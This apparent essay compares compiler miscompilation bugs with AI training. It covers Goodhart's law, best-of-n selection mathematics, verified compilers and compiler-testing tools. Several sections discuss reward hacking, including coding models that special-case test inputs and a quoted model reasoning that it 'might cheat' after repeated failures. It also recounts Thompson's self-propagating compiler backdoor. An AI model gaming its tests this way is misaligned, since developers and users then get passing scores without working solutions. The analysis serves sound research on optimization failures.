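# Does stronger optimization against a specification predictably produce unintended AI behavior? Evidence from compiler bugs and model training

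## Optimizing compilers, trained models and what each must preserve

A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller, but must not change what the program does. Developers of AI systems optimize in another sense, by training a model to earn higher scores on a reward or a suite of tests. People judge the results of both compilers and models against a stated standard, called a specification. Both sometimes produce behavior that departs from the intended objective, which is what the specification's writers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The question is whether that departure grows as the optimization gets stronger, and whether anyone could forecast it.

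Compilers are convenient for studying this question because users set the strength of optimization with a command-line option, so anyone can compile the same program with weak and strong optimization and compare the results. There are also written standards for what a C or C++ program must do, and the developers of GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compiler projects, keep public bug records. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported 79 bugs to GCC and 202 to LLVM over three years, the latter about 2% of all the bug reports LLVM had received. The standards define what a source program means, but Yang and colleagues point out that compiler developers never wrote down precisely, and sometimes never wrote down at all, when many individual optimizations are safe.

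### From source code to machine code

*LLVM*, a chapter by Lattner, the project's original author, describes the usual compiler design as three stages. The front end reads the source text, checks it for errors and builds a tree representing it. The compiler then converts the tree into an intermediate representation, a simple internal language independent of both the source language and the processor. The optimizer, or middle end, rewrites the program's intermediate representation. The back end turns the result into machine code: it selects instructions, decides which values to keep in registers (the processor's few, very fast storage slots) and orders the instructions.

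The middle end does its work in passes, stages that each analyze or rewrite the program. LLVM's documentation separates analysis passes, which only collect facts, from transform passes, which change the program and may rely on those facts. Loop-invariant code motion is a typical transform pass. If a loop reads the same memory location a thousand times, the pass can move the read in front of the loop and do it once. That is safe only if nothing inside the loop writes to the location, so the pass consults an analysis of which pointers can refer to the same memory. Many rewrites have this shape: find a pattern, check that replacing it is safe in this spot, replace it. The check can matter even for something as plain as turning X − X into 0, which Lattner notes is valid for integers but not always for floating-point numbers. (Infinity minus infinity, for one, is not zero.)

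An optimization level selects a bundle of such rewrites. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, a chapter of the compiler's manual, lists them by name:

| Level | What GCC turns on |
|---|---|
| -O0 | Almost nothing. This is the default: GCC skips most passes, compiles quickly and keeps the program easy to debug |
| -O1 | 48 named settings that cost little compilation time, such as removing unused code and moving fixed computations out of loops |
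| -O2 | 54 more, which brings in nearly every optimization that does not trade size for speed |
| -O3 | 13 more, most of them for restructuring loops |
| -Os | The -O2 set without the few settings that often enlarge code, plus tuning for small size |

The exact sets vary with the target processor, and some optimizations have no named setting. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, has similar optimization levels. Lattner counts no optimizer passes at -O0 and 67 at -O3 in version 2.8, an old release.

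These levels rank optimization by strength but do not measure how much stronger each level is than the last. The step from -O1 to -O2 adds four times as many settings as the step from -O2 to -O3, and -Os falls outside the ranking because it optimizes for size. GCC's developers state that another level, -Ofast, disregards strict standards compliance and includes optimizations that are not valid for every standard-compliant program. When a program misbehaves under -Ofast, the compiler may therefore be doing what the user requested.

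### What "the same meaning" requires

A compiler's front end represents a function that returns x * 8 as a multiplication. In the middle end, an LLVM pass called instcombine replaces the multiplication with a left shift by 3, as it does with other constant powers of two. Shifting a binary number left by three places appends three zeros, and each zero doubles the number, so 101 (5) becomes 101000 (40). If the result is too large for the register, both operations lose the same high bits. The two forms therefore give the same result for every input, and the shift is usually faster.

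The back end may then choose different instructions. *Multiplying with a constant* (Godbolt, 2025) shows that on x86 processors, compilers often do small multiplications with an instruction designed for computing addresses, and use a shift to multiply by 16. To multiply by 522, the compiler used an ordinary multiply instruction. When Godbolt rewrote that product by hand as a sum of three shifts, the compiler recognized the sum and produced the same single multiplication, because it is faster on modern processors.

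In C, this freedom is called the "as if" rule. Oracle (2015) describes it as a general license to deviate from the abstract machine, the idealized computer the standard uses to define what programs do, so long as the behavior of a valid program stays the same. The equivalent C++ rule, in the *General principles* chapter of a draft of the standard, requires the compiled program to produce the same observable behavior as one of the executions the abstract machine allows. Observable behavior consists of what the program has written to files by the time it ends, its exchanges with interactive devices, and its accesses to variables the programmer has marked "volatile", typically because hardware may read or change them.

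A compiler may change everything else. The C standard's section *Program execution* lets it skip a calculation if nothing uses the result and no needed side effect depends on it. The standard does not require it to preserve running time or the values that variables hold along the way. At -O0, GCC preserves more than the standard requires. A programmer can stop the program between two statements, change a variable, and get exactly the results they would expect from the source code. Higher optimization levels give up some of this, so a correct optimization can remove something a programmer cared about. The guarantee also covers only valid programs. The standard imposes no requirements on program actions with undefined behavior, so the compiler has no meaning to preserve for them.

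### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Model training has no source program whose meaning it must preserve. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents its subject as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. One common version, used for language models that answer questions or write code, is essentially a loop.

1. Sample. The model receives a task and writes several answers, say eight, drawing each according to its own probabilities.
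2. Score. A program gives each answer a number. It may run a test suite, or it may use a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Reinforce. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight and adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely.

In its simplest form, the adjustment for an answer y to a task x is proportional to

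(r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r(y) is the score, r̄ the average score, π(y | x) the probability the model gives to that answer, and the gradient ∇ the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest. Developers repeat the loop many times over many tasks.

An answer's quality affects this formula only through its score. A program that solves the problem and one that merely recognizes the test inputs are reinforced equally if both pass. The loop can also reinforce only what the model produces. If all eight answers fail, every score equals the average, so the adjustment is zero.

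Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of pressure without any training. The model writes n answers, the scoring program ranks them, and the user receives the top one. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and raising n selects more strongly for a high score.

To compare such different procedures, researchers often measure how far each one has moved the model's output from where it started. The usual measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained model π and a starting model π₀ it is

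KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over answers y drawn from π of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training moves the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

For best-of-n there is a neat formula. Rank every answer the starting model might give by its score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n samples lands near u with a density n·uⁿ⁻¹ times the ordinary one, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

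KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact when ties in score are negligible, and an upper limit otherwise. Four samples give 0.64, 16 give 1.84, and 256 give 4.55. Increasing the samples sixteenfold, from 16 to 256, adds only 2.7.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, to keep the model near its starting point. This penalty is the closest equivalent in the training loop to the requirement that a compiler preserve a program's meaning, but the resemblance is weak. The penalty limits how far the model's probabilities move, whether or not the change is an improvement. A model can therefore be penalized more for learning to do a task properly than for learning a single shortcut.

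A second difference is that a compiler improves speed or size under a separate requirement to preserve the program's meaning, so a wrong translation is still wrong however fast it runs. In reinforcement learning, the reward is both what training optimizes and the standard for judging the result, so whatever the reward leaves out is unprotected unless developers add safeguards.

### Pressure and difficulty

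Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for or reinforces higher scores. For a compiler, the score is the speed or size of the compiled code, and the optimization level serves as a measure of pressure. For an AI system, the measure is the number of training steps, the number of samples, or the KL divergence from the starting model. These measures can disagree, since a long training run with a strong KL penalty may move a model less than a short run without one.

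Task difficulty is how unlikely a system is to succeed by legitimate means. For an AI system, one can estimate it from the share of attempts in which the starting model solves the task honestly. For a compiler, the task is to translate a particular program correctly, and what makes a program hard to translate is less obvious. Unusual code may be one factor. Yang and colleagues attribute part of their success in finding compiler bugs to atypical combinations of language features, which compilers' fixed test suites rarely cover. Program size may be another factor. In test campaigns of equal length, they found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty because a larger program contains more things that can go wrong.

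Optimization pressure and task difficulty are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together. Suppose a model solves an easy task in half its attempts and a hard one in 1% of them, and a developer wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The easy task needs five samples and the hard one about 300. If the 300 samples produce more cheating than the five, the cause may be the extra sampling, the scarcity of honest solutions, or both. The same problem arises in training when developers spend more steps on the tasks their models still fail.

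The link is looser with compilers. A program full of nested loops gives the -O3 passes far more to rewrite than a few lines of arithmetic, so the same level can mean more optimization on a harder program. But users do not always choose higher levels for bigger inputs. GCC's developers recommend -O1 for large machine-generated code because the algorithms at higher levels scale worse. An experimenter can also hold the program fixed and change only the level. Yang and colleagues did this with a million random programs, compiling each at -O0, -O1, -O2, -Os and -O3. The matching experiment on an AI system would keep the tasks fixed and vary only the number of samples or training steps.

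### What "unintended" can mean

Unintended behavior can have quite different causes. In some cases, a system breaks its specification, as a compiler does when it miscompiles, silently producing a program that behaves differently from its source. Yang and colleagues give the example of a tiny function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it to return true. The standard GCC release that Ubuntu had heavily patched to make its version did not have the bug. The bug appeared at every optimization level, including -O0, so an optimizing compiler can have errors that don't depend on how strongly it is told to optimize.

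A system may also obey its specification and defeat the purpose behind it. While tidying up some C code, the developers of Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely, introduced an operation that shifted the number 1 left by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. The C standard leaves that operation undefined. Yang and colleagues recount that the compiler used this freedom to reduce a security check to an instruction that does nothing. This broke no rule, but it removed the check the code was written to perform. The same happens in reward hacking, where an AI system scores well without doing the intended task, as when a coding model passes its tests by special-casing the test inputs.

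A system may also simply fail. A compiler that crashes while compiling a valid program produces no compiled program, so its user knows at once that something is wrong. The failure is just as visible when a coding model's program fails its tests. For AI systems, this kind of failure is hard to tell apart from breaking the specification, because when the specification is a score, both produce a low score. Silent miscompilation has no exact counterpart there, but a high score can hide the other problem, an answer that meets the stated standard and misses its purpose.

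## Three explanations: pressure, difficulty and missing checks

Researchers explain unintended behavior in optimized systems in three main ways. Some blame optimization pressure, because the harder a process searches for high scores, the more it selects results that exploit errors in the score. Others attribute mistakes and shortcuts to difficulty, meaning intricate work and tasks the system cannot solve honestly, and argue that strong optimization merely tends to accompany such tasks. A third group blames missing checks and argues that optimization does no harm as long as something tests every result against a complete specification. All three explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different remedies.

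### Pressure: optimization amplifies small errors

A number drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds 4. Garrabrant (2018) uses a similar example in *Optimization Amplifies* to argue that searching many options and keeping the most extreme one makes very unlikely outcomes likely. These include unlikely errors, even without an adversary.

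Garrabrant's other example concerns a small mistake in the target. From a set of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 is picked, and then the target is changed to 0.501. With ten numbers the change hardly matters, because the largest number is picked 51% of the time under 0.499 and 49% of the time under 0.501. With 1,000 numbers, the largest is picked 93% of the time under 0.499 and 7% under 0.501. With a million, the first target almost always picks out the largest number and the second the smallest. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision "even to achieve approximate correctness in practice".

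The economist Charles Goodhart described the general idea in 1975, writing about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

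- Regressional. The score equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. The winner is usually less good than its score suggests.
- Extremal. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up.
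- Causal. Acting on the score breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the score without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial. Someone with different goals takes advantage of the score. In the usual story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental because it occurs with every inexact measure. They also state the pressure view directly, writing that how much any of these effects matters depends on "the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy", where the proxy is the score that stands in for the goal.

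Some variants are easier to forecast than others. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional kind looks the easiest to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount high scores by the right amount. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply once the search moves beyond ordinary cases, and data from those cases may not show that the change is coming.

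In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the pressure view to language models. They argue that any reward compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, then receive the same score, and strong optimization pushes the model toward whichever is easier to produce. When developers revise the evaluator, the model adapts again. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

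*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a simple case to show that optimizing an imperfect score need not cause harm. If a score equals true quality plus a constant, every value is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so selecting the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Compression can also discard information without changing which answer is best. Harm depends on whether the score overrates some answers relative to others and whether the search can reach those answers.

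### A growing gap and a falling true value

"Optimization makes things diverge" can mean that the score increasingly overstates the true value, or that the true value itself gets worse. To separate these, suppose each answer has a true value V and a score U = V + E, where the error E is independent of V, and V and E are both standard normal. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest U among n samples.

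Each score is the sum of V and E, two independent standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normals averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. V and E contribute equally to the sum, so on average each accounts for half of the best score.

| Samples | Average score U of the winner | Average true value V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
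| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows as n increases, but so does the true value. Someone who draws 1,000 samples gets a better answer than someone who draws ten, and is wrong only if they treat the score as the true value. The gap is also easy to predict. If the error had three times the variance of V, the winner's true value would be a quarter of its score.

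Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and true value shrinks toward zero, so the score becomes nearly useless for ranking them, but their average true value keeps rising.

The result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. The normal distribution is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by considering how a very high score is most likely to arise. If V and E are both normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from an even split of 5 and 5 as from a V of 0 and an E of 10. If V stays normal but the probability density of E falls only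 in proportion to 1/(1 + |E|)^4, the second combination becomes over 20,000 times as likely as the even split, so an answer with a score of 10 is probably an ordinary answer with a huge error.

In the heavy-tailed example, the true value V rises under light selection, then sinks back toward its starting average as selection gets stronger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for cases where V and the error E are independent. If E has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, strong selection raises the average V without limit. If E is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V returns to what it was without selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" to mean losing all the benefit of optimizing, by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, as its authors explain in a reply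 to a reader. Under independence, the outcome cannot be worse than a random answer.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails either. Suppose answers with an error above 1,000 appear once in a billion attempts. Training that makes them appear once in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013. If errors above a million appear once in 10¹⁸ attempts, making them appear once in a million adds as much to the score with a divergence of only 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some models can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while their true value hardly improves.

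The average gap is better constrained when the errors have a limited range. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the possible errors span a range of width M, moving a model by a KL divergence of d changes the average gap by at most M√(d/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore change it by at most a tenth of the range, but at a divergence of 2 the bound equals the whole range and gives no protection. A larger divergence also doesn't always mean a larger gap. In one of Wahi's examples, a divergence of 0.28 reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.15, while a divergence of 0.013 in another direction raises it to 0.40.

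### When more selection makes the answer worse

Strong optimization can lower the true value V even when errors are light-tailed, if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had found that optimizing a reward model hard enough lowered true performance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depending on quality explain the conflict. They construct a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality and occur only for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1. The highest scores still come from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the average V of the selected answers approaches zero as selection gets stronger.

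For normal distributions there is an exact formula. If V has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, the average true value of answers with score U is

V = U × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the multiplier is one half, as in the earlier table. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, scoring errors tend to favor worse answers and the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed version in which strong selection drives true value to its minimum, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

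Wahi works through a case with just five possible answers. The best one has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.80, and the model gives it 16% of the time. Two rarer answers, given 3.5% and 0.5% of the time, have true qualities of only 0.4 and 0.1 but score 0.92 and 1.00. Best-of-n sampling on Wahi's numbers gives:

| Samples | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
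| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight samples usually include the good answer but not the rare bad ones. A hundred samples leave the user slightly worse off than one. Wahi then changes the scores so that the most overrated answer is a worthless one that the model already gives half the time. Quality now falls immediately, to 0.18 with two samples. In both cases, the scores alone are not enough to predict when quality will start to fall. The prediction also requires knowing which answers the scorer overrates and how often the model produces them.

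### Difficulty: hard work goes wrong

Supporters of the difficulty view can accept this mathematics and still doubt that it describes most failures. A compiler at -O3 runs more passes, each with safety conditions that a developer had to work out and could get wrong. It doesn't search for programs that wrongly pass as correct translations. On this account, higher optimization levels have more bugs because they contain more intricate code, and a program with unusual features exercises more of that code. The GCC error that made 1 greater than 255 appeared even at -O0, where GCC does almost no optimization.

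For AI systems, one version of the argument compares failures to accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model answers the same question 30 times and gives the same wrong answer each time, the error is bias. If its answers scatter, much of the error is variance. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues expect that as models take on harder tasks with longer chains of reasoning and action, variance will make up more of the error, and failures will look more like "industrial accidents". They are arguing against the idea of an AI that consistently pursues a goal of its own. They conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important, so they are not dismissing errors in the reward.

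Difficulty might also lead to deliberate cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that "difficult or impossible tasks create an internal state of pressure", meaning a strain inside the model that builds as attempts fail. This is different from optimization pressure. The paper quotes the open model GPT-OSS-20B after 23 failures on a hard programming problem: "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat".

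A simpler mechanism needs no inner state. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) hypothesizes that a model in training will exploit a loophole when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. Making the task harder would therefore have much the same effect as making the loophole easier to find.

For example, suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000 on any task, and the tests pass both cheats and honest solutions. On a task that the model solves honestly half the time, about 0.2% of its passing answers are cheats. On a task that it solves honestly 1% of the time, about 9% are. On an impossible task, every passing answer is a cheat. The share of cheats rises because honest solutions become rarer, even though the model is no more inclined to cheat on harder tasks.

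Drawing more samples does not change these percentages, because the tests do not distinguish between passing answers, but it does make it more likely that at least one answer passes. On the task with a 1% honest success rate, a single sample gives the user a cheat 0.1% of the time, and the best of 300 does so about 9% of the time. On the easier task, 300 samples raise the rate only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Pressure and difficulty therefore amplify each other's effects, and neither alone explains how often the user gets a cheat.

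The arithmetic also leaves out learning. During training, a cheat that works on many tasks is reinforced on all of them, so its rate may not stay at one in 1,000. This is the best reply in favor of the pressure explanation. A hard task may prompt the cheating, but earlier optimization may have trained the model to favor passing so strongly that it cheats instead of reporting that it is stuck.

### Missing checks: optimize whatever you can verify

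Compiler research also supplies the best argument that strong optimization can be safe. Chlipala's *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* starts from a compiler with a machine-checked proof that every compiled program behaves like its source. This compiler can compile its own source code. By the theorem, the new compiler behaves like that source code, which the proof already covers, so it is also correct, and it may be faster. By induction, correctness holds after any number of rounds of recompilation.

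The proof does not depend on the number of rounds or on how much faster the compiler gets. Chlipala names CakeML as the most prominent verified compiler that compiles itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself because its developers wrote it in a different language from the one it compiles.

The check has to cover the program that actually runs. Chlipala recalls a trick that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker modifies a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and to insert the same modifications whenever it compiles itself. The attacker installs this compiler and then deletes the changes from its source code. Every copy of either program compiled from then on contains the attack, but their source code is clean, so reading it would never reveal the attack.

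*When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) extends the argument beyond compilers. It argues that safety depends on understanding the optimization process, the measure it optimizes and the set of possible candidates. Finding the line that best fits some data is safe no matter how hard a computer searches, because every candidate is a harmless line. A search over recurrent neural networks may not be safe, because those networks can implement arbitrary programs. A later post in the same series, *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, recommends keeping poorly understood parts small. For example, a neural network could build a 3D model of a room from camera footage, people could compare the model with the real room, and ordinary code could plan a route through it.

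In the selection example, a perfect check would remove the error E and raise the average true value of the answer selected from 1,000 from 2.29 to 3.24. Better checking would make strong optimization more useful as well as safer.

A program can meet its specification and still leak secrets if the specification is incomplete. In Chlipala's example, an email server may list messages in any order, so it could choose an order that reveals what is in the boss's inbox. Compilers have the same freedom by design, because one source program has many correct translations. A compiler that serves several customers could use that freedom to leak one customer's code to another. Even if the answers are fixed, the time a program takes to produce them can reveal secrets, and a specification that covers only inputs and outputs doesn't restrict timing.

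Chlipala's suggested fix is to define a menu of fixed, safe behaviors and let the system pick one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once". That requires people to describe the menu precisely. In another essay, Chlipala argues that natural language is too ambiguous for requirements when software is generated without human oversight, and that specifications in formal logic should replace it. Many tasks that people give to language models, such as writing a helpful reply, have no such specification.

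Chlipala also notes that existing verified compilers do only a "relatively tame search" through possible programs. The induction would still hold for a wider search, but the search would be more likely to find any gap in the specification. Similarly, if a nearly complete check wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100,000, it will almost certainly stop all the bad answers when given ten, but will let through about ten when given a million.

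### Predictions that separate the explanations

These views are hard to tell apart in everyday use because harder tasks receive more optimization and weaker checking, but experiments can change one factor at a time. Each prediction in the table comes from the simplest form of the view.

| Experiment | Pressure | Difficulty | Missing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pressure with the task fixed | Divergence grows | Little change | Divergence grows only where the check has gaps |
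| Raise difficulty with pressure fixed | Little change | Divergence grows | Divergence grows only where the check has gaps |
| Add a complete check and keep optimizing | Divergence returns wherever the check turns out to be incomplete | Failures continue, but users can see them | Divergence stops |

When an experimenter raises pressure on a fixed task, the explanation they reach can depend on what they measure. In the cheating example, drawing more samples raised the share of users who received a cheat, so a researcher who reported only that result would attribute the cheating to pressure. The share of cheats among passing answers did not change, so a researcher who reported only that result would attribute the cheating to difficulty.

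Testing the effect of difficulty requires tasks that get harder while the opportunities to cheat stay the same. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses games for this. It adds disks to the Tower of Hanoi, shuffles a sliding puzzle more times or allows fewer guesses in Wordle, and leaves the same two loopholes open at every level. The model stays fixed during such a test, but its earlier training still affects how it behaves. If it cheats more at harder levels, difficulty could be bringing out a habit that optimization pressure created.

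A complete check is the hardest condition to arrange. Compiler developers can come close with translation validation, which proves that the output of a single compilation keeps the meaning of the source. The nearest equivalent in AI is formal mathematics, where a program can check each line of a proof and reject an invalid one however many attempts the model makes. The program still cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so any remaining divergence should appear between the two.

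## How compiler bugs were found

A compiler crash is obvious, but noticing a silent miscompilation requires knowing what the compiled program should have printed, and nobody knows that for a randomly generated program. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, each of which finds some kinds of bug more easily than others. Their choice of method therefore affects what the public bug records can show about optimization.

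### Comparing several compilers

Differential testing lets a tester find compiler bugs without knowing a program's correct output. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the executables and compares their outputs. If the program is valid and has only one meaning, the outputs should match, so a mismatch means that at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which.

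Yang and colleagues wrote a program generator called Csmith for this kind of testing. Each program it generates performs a long series of calculations and prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of the program's global variables.

The hard part is making sure each program has only one meaning. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as overflowing a signed integer. It also leaves 52 other choices open to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. If a program depends on any of these, correct compilers can produce code that gives different results.

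Csmith avoids some of the problems by the way it writes programs, for example by giving every variable an initial value. It handles others by adding checks to the generated program, such as wrapping arithmetic in functions that test for overflow. For pointers, it tracks what each one might refer to as it writes the program, and discards any new code that could misuse one. Loops make this harder because writing through a pointer at the top of a loop may be safe the first time round but not the second, if a later line sets the pointer to null. Csmith therefore rechecks each loop after finishing it, and deletes code from the end until the loop is safe.

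A majority vote fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's intermediate representation, and different compilers use very different representations.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they fix the bug.

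Csmith's random programs exposed bugs that GCC's own test suite had missed, even though they ran little compiler code that the suite didn't already run. The test suite ran 75.13% of the lines in GCC's source code, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this to 75.58%. Yang and colleagues had expected the programs to reach more untested parts of the compilers, and their best guess is that line coverage is too shallow a measure. For example, a test that multiplies by 8 runs the lines that turn multiplications into shifts, but it would miss a bug in those lines that appears only with a different constant.

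### Deleting code that never runs

Differential testing across compilers needs at least two compilers for the same language, and it is hard to steer random programs toward particular optimizations. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, introduced a method that needs only one compiler and can start from any existing program. This small C function shows the idea:

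```
int f(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        if (i > 10)
            total = total * 7;
        total = total + i;
    }
    return total;
}
```

For n = 4, the function returns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the multiplication never runs. Deleting the `if` statement and the multiplication cannot change the result for n = 4, although it would for n = 12, so the two versions are equivalent "modulo" the chosen input. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every n, so it may compile the two versions very differently. Without the multiplication, the loop is a plain sum, which a compiler may replace with the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the shorter version returns anything but 10 for n = 4, the compiler has a bug.

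Le and colleagues automated this in a tool called Orion. It runs a program, records which statements never execute, deletes some of them at random and checks that the output stays the same. If the original program has no undefined behavior, the shortened versions have none either, since they run only code that the original ran. Orion has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with about 40,000 for Csmith.

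One bug came from a program in GCC's test suite that every compiler tested had compiled correctly. The program passes three small structures to a function, which aborts if any of the values are wrong. The values are all correct, so none of the function's ten calls to abort ever run. Orion deleted five of them, which made the function short enough for Clang to inline, or copy into the place that calls it. The source program was still valid, but according to LLVM's developers, one compiler pass introduced undefined behavior by turning the initialization of a three-byte structure into a single four-byte read. Because this read went past the end of the structure, another pass treated it as undefined and left out instructions that the program needed.

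In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports about GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs. The confirmed bugs were 95 miscompilations, 33 crashes and 19 cases of extremely slow compilation. Miscompilations made up about two-thirds of Orion's confirmed bugs, compared with about one-third of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported to the same two projects.

### Shrinking a failing program

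Both methods tend to produce very large failing programs. The Csmith programs that Le and colleagues used averaged 4,590 lines. Compiler developers ignore reports of wrong output based on huge random programs, so the tester has to cut the program down to a few lines that the compiler obviously gets wrong.

Test-case reduction automates most of this work. A reducer deletes part of the program, recompiles it and runs it again. If the outputs still differ, the reducer keeps the deletion and tries another. But a deletion can make the program invalid. For example, if the reducer removes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program reads an uninitialized variable, and its outputs may differ even if none of the compilers has a bug. The reducer keeps the deletion anyway because it checks only whether the outputs differ. Yang and colleagues found that the existing reducers for C did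 this, and called the results "small but useless". The reducer is itself an optimizer with an incomplete specification, because it searches for the shortest program with mismatched outputs without requiring the program to be valid.

Yang and colleagues caught invalid programs with compiler warnings, run-time checkers and manual work. Le and colleagues alternated between a fast reducer and a more thorough one until neither could shrink the program further, and used several analysis tools to reject programs with undefined behavior. When they tested variants of several open-source programs, they found many mismatches but could reduce only one, a GCC crash, enough to report it. Publicly reported bugs are therefore more likely to be ones that a short program can trigger.

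### Proving a translation correct

Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover every input. Alive, a project from 2015, used proofs to check LLVM's peephole optimizations, which replace a few neighboring instructions with more efficient ones. As Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, a developer uses Alive's own language to describe a rewrite and the conditions under which it should be safe. A solver then either proves the rewrite correct or finds an input for which it fails. Alive's developers verified more than 300 rewrites this way and discovered eight miscompilation bugs.

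One of the eight bugs was in the optimization that replaces multiplication by a power of two with a shift. In signed 32-bit arithmetic, the constant with only its highest bit set is −2,147,483,648. Multiplying 1 by this constant does not overflow, but LLVM treats shifting 1 left by 31 places as a signed overflow. LLVM copied the multiplication's "never overflows" mark to the shift, so later passes could wrongly assume that this case never happened. A random test would find the bug only if it multiplied an affected value by that constant and then triggered a later pass that relied on the false mark.

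Alive checks a written description of a rewrite. Its successor Alive2, from 2021, performs translation validation: it compares an actual LLVM function before and after optimization. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out the condition that it tests. For every input:

- If the original function triggers immediate undefined behavior, such as dividing by zero, the new one may do anything.
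- If the original returns "poison", LLVM's term for the result of an operation that broke a promise such as "this never overflows", the new one may return anything but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
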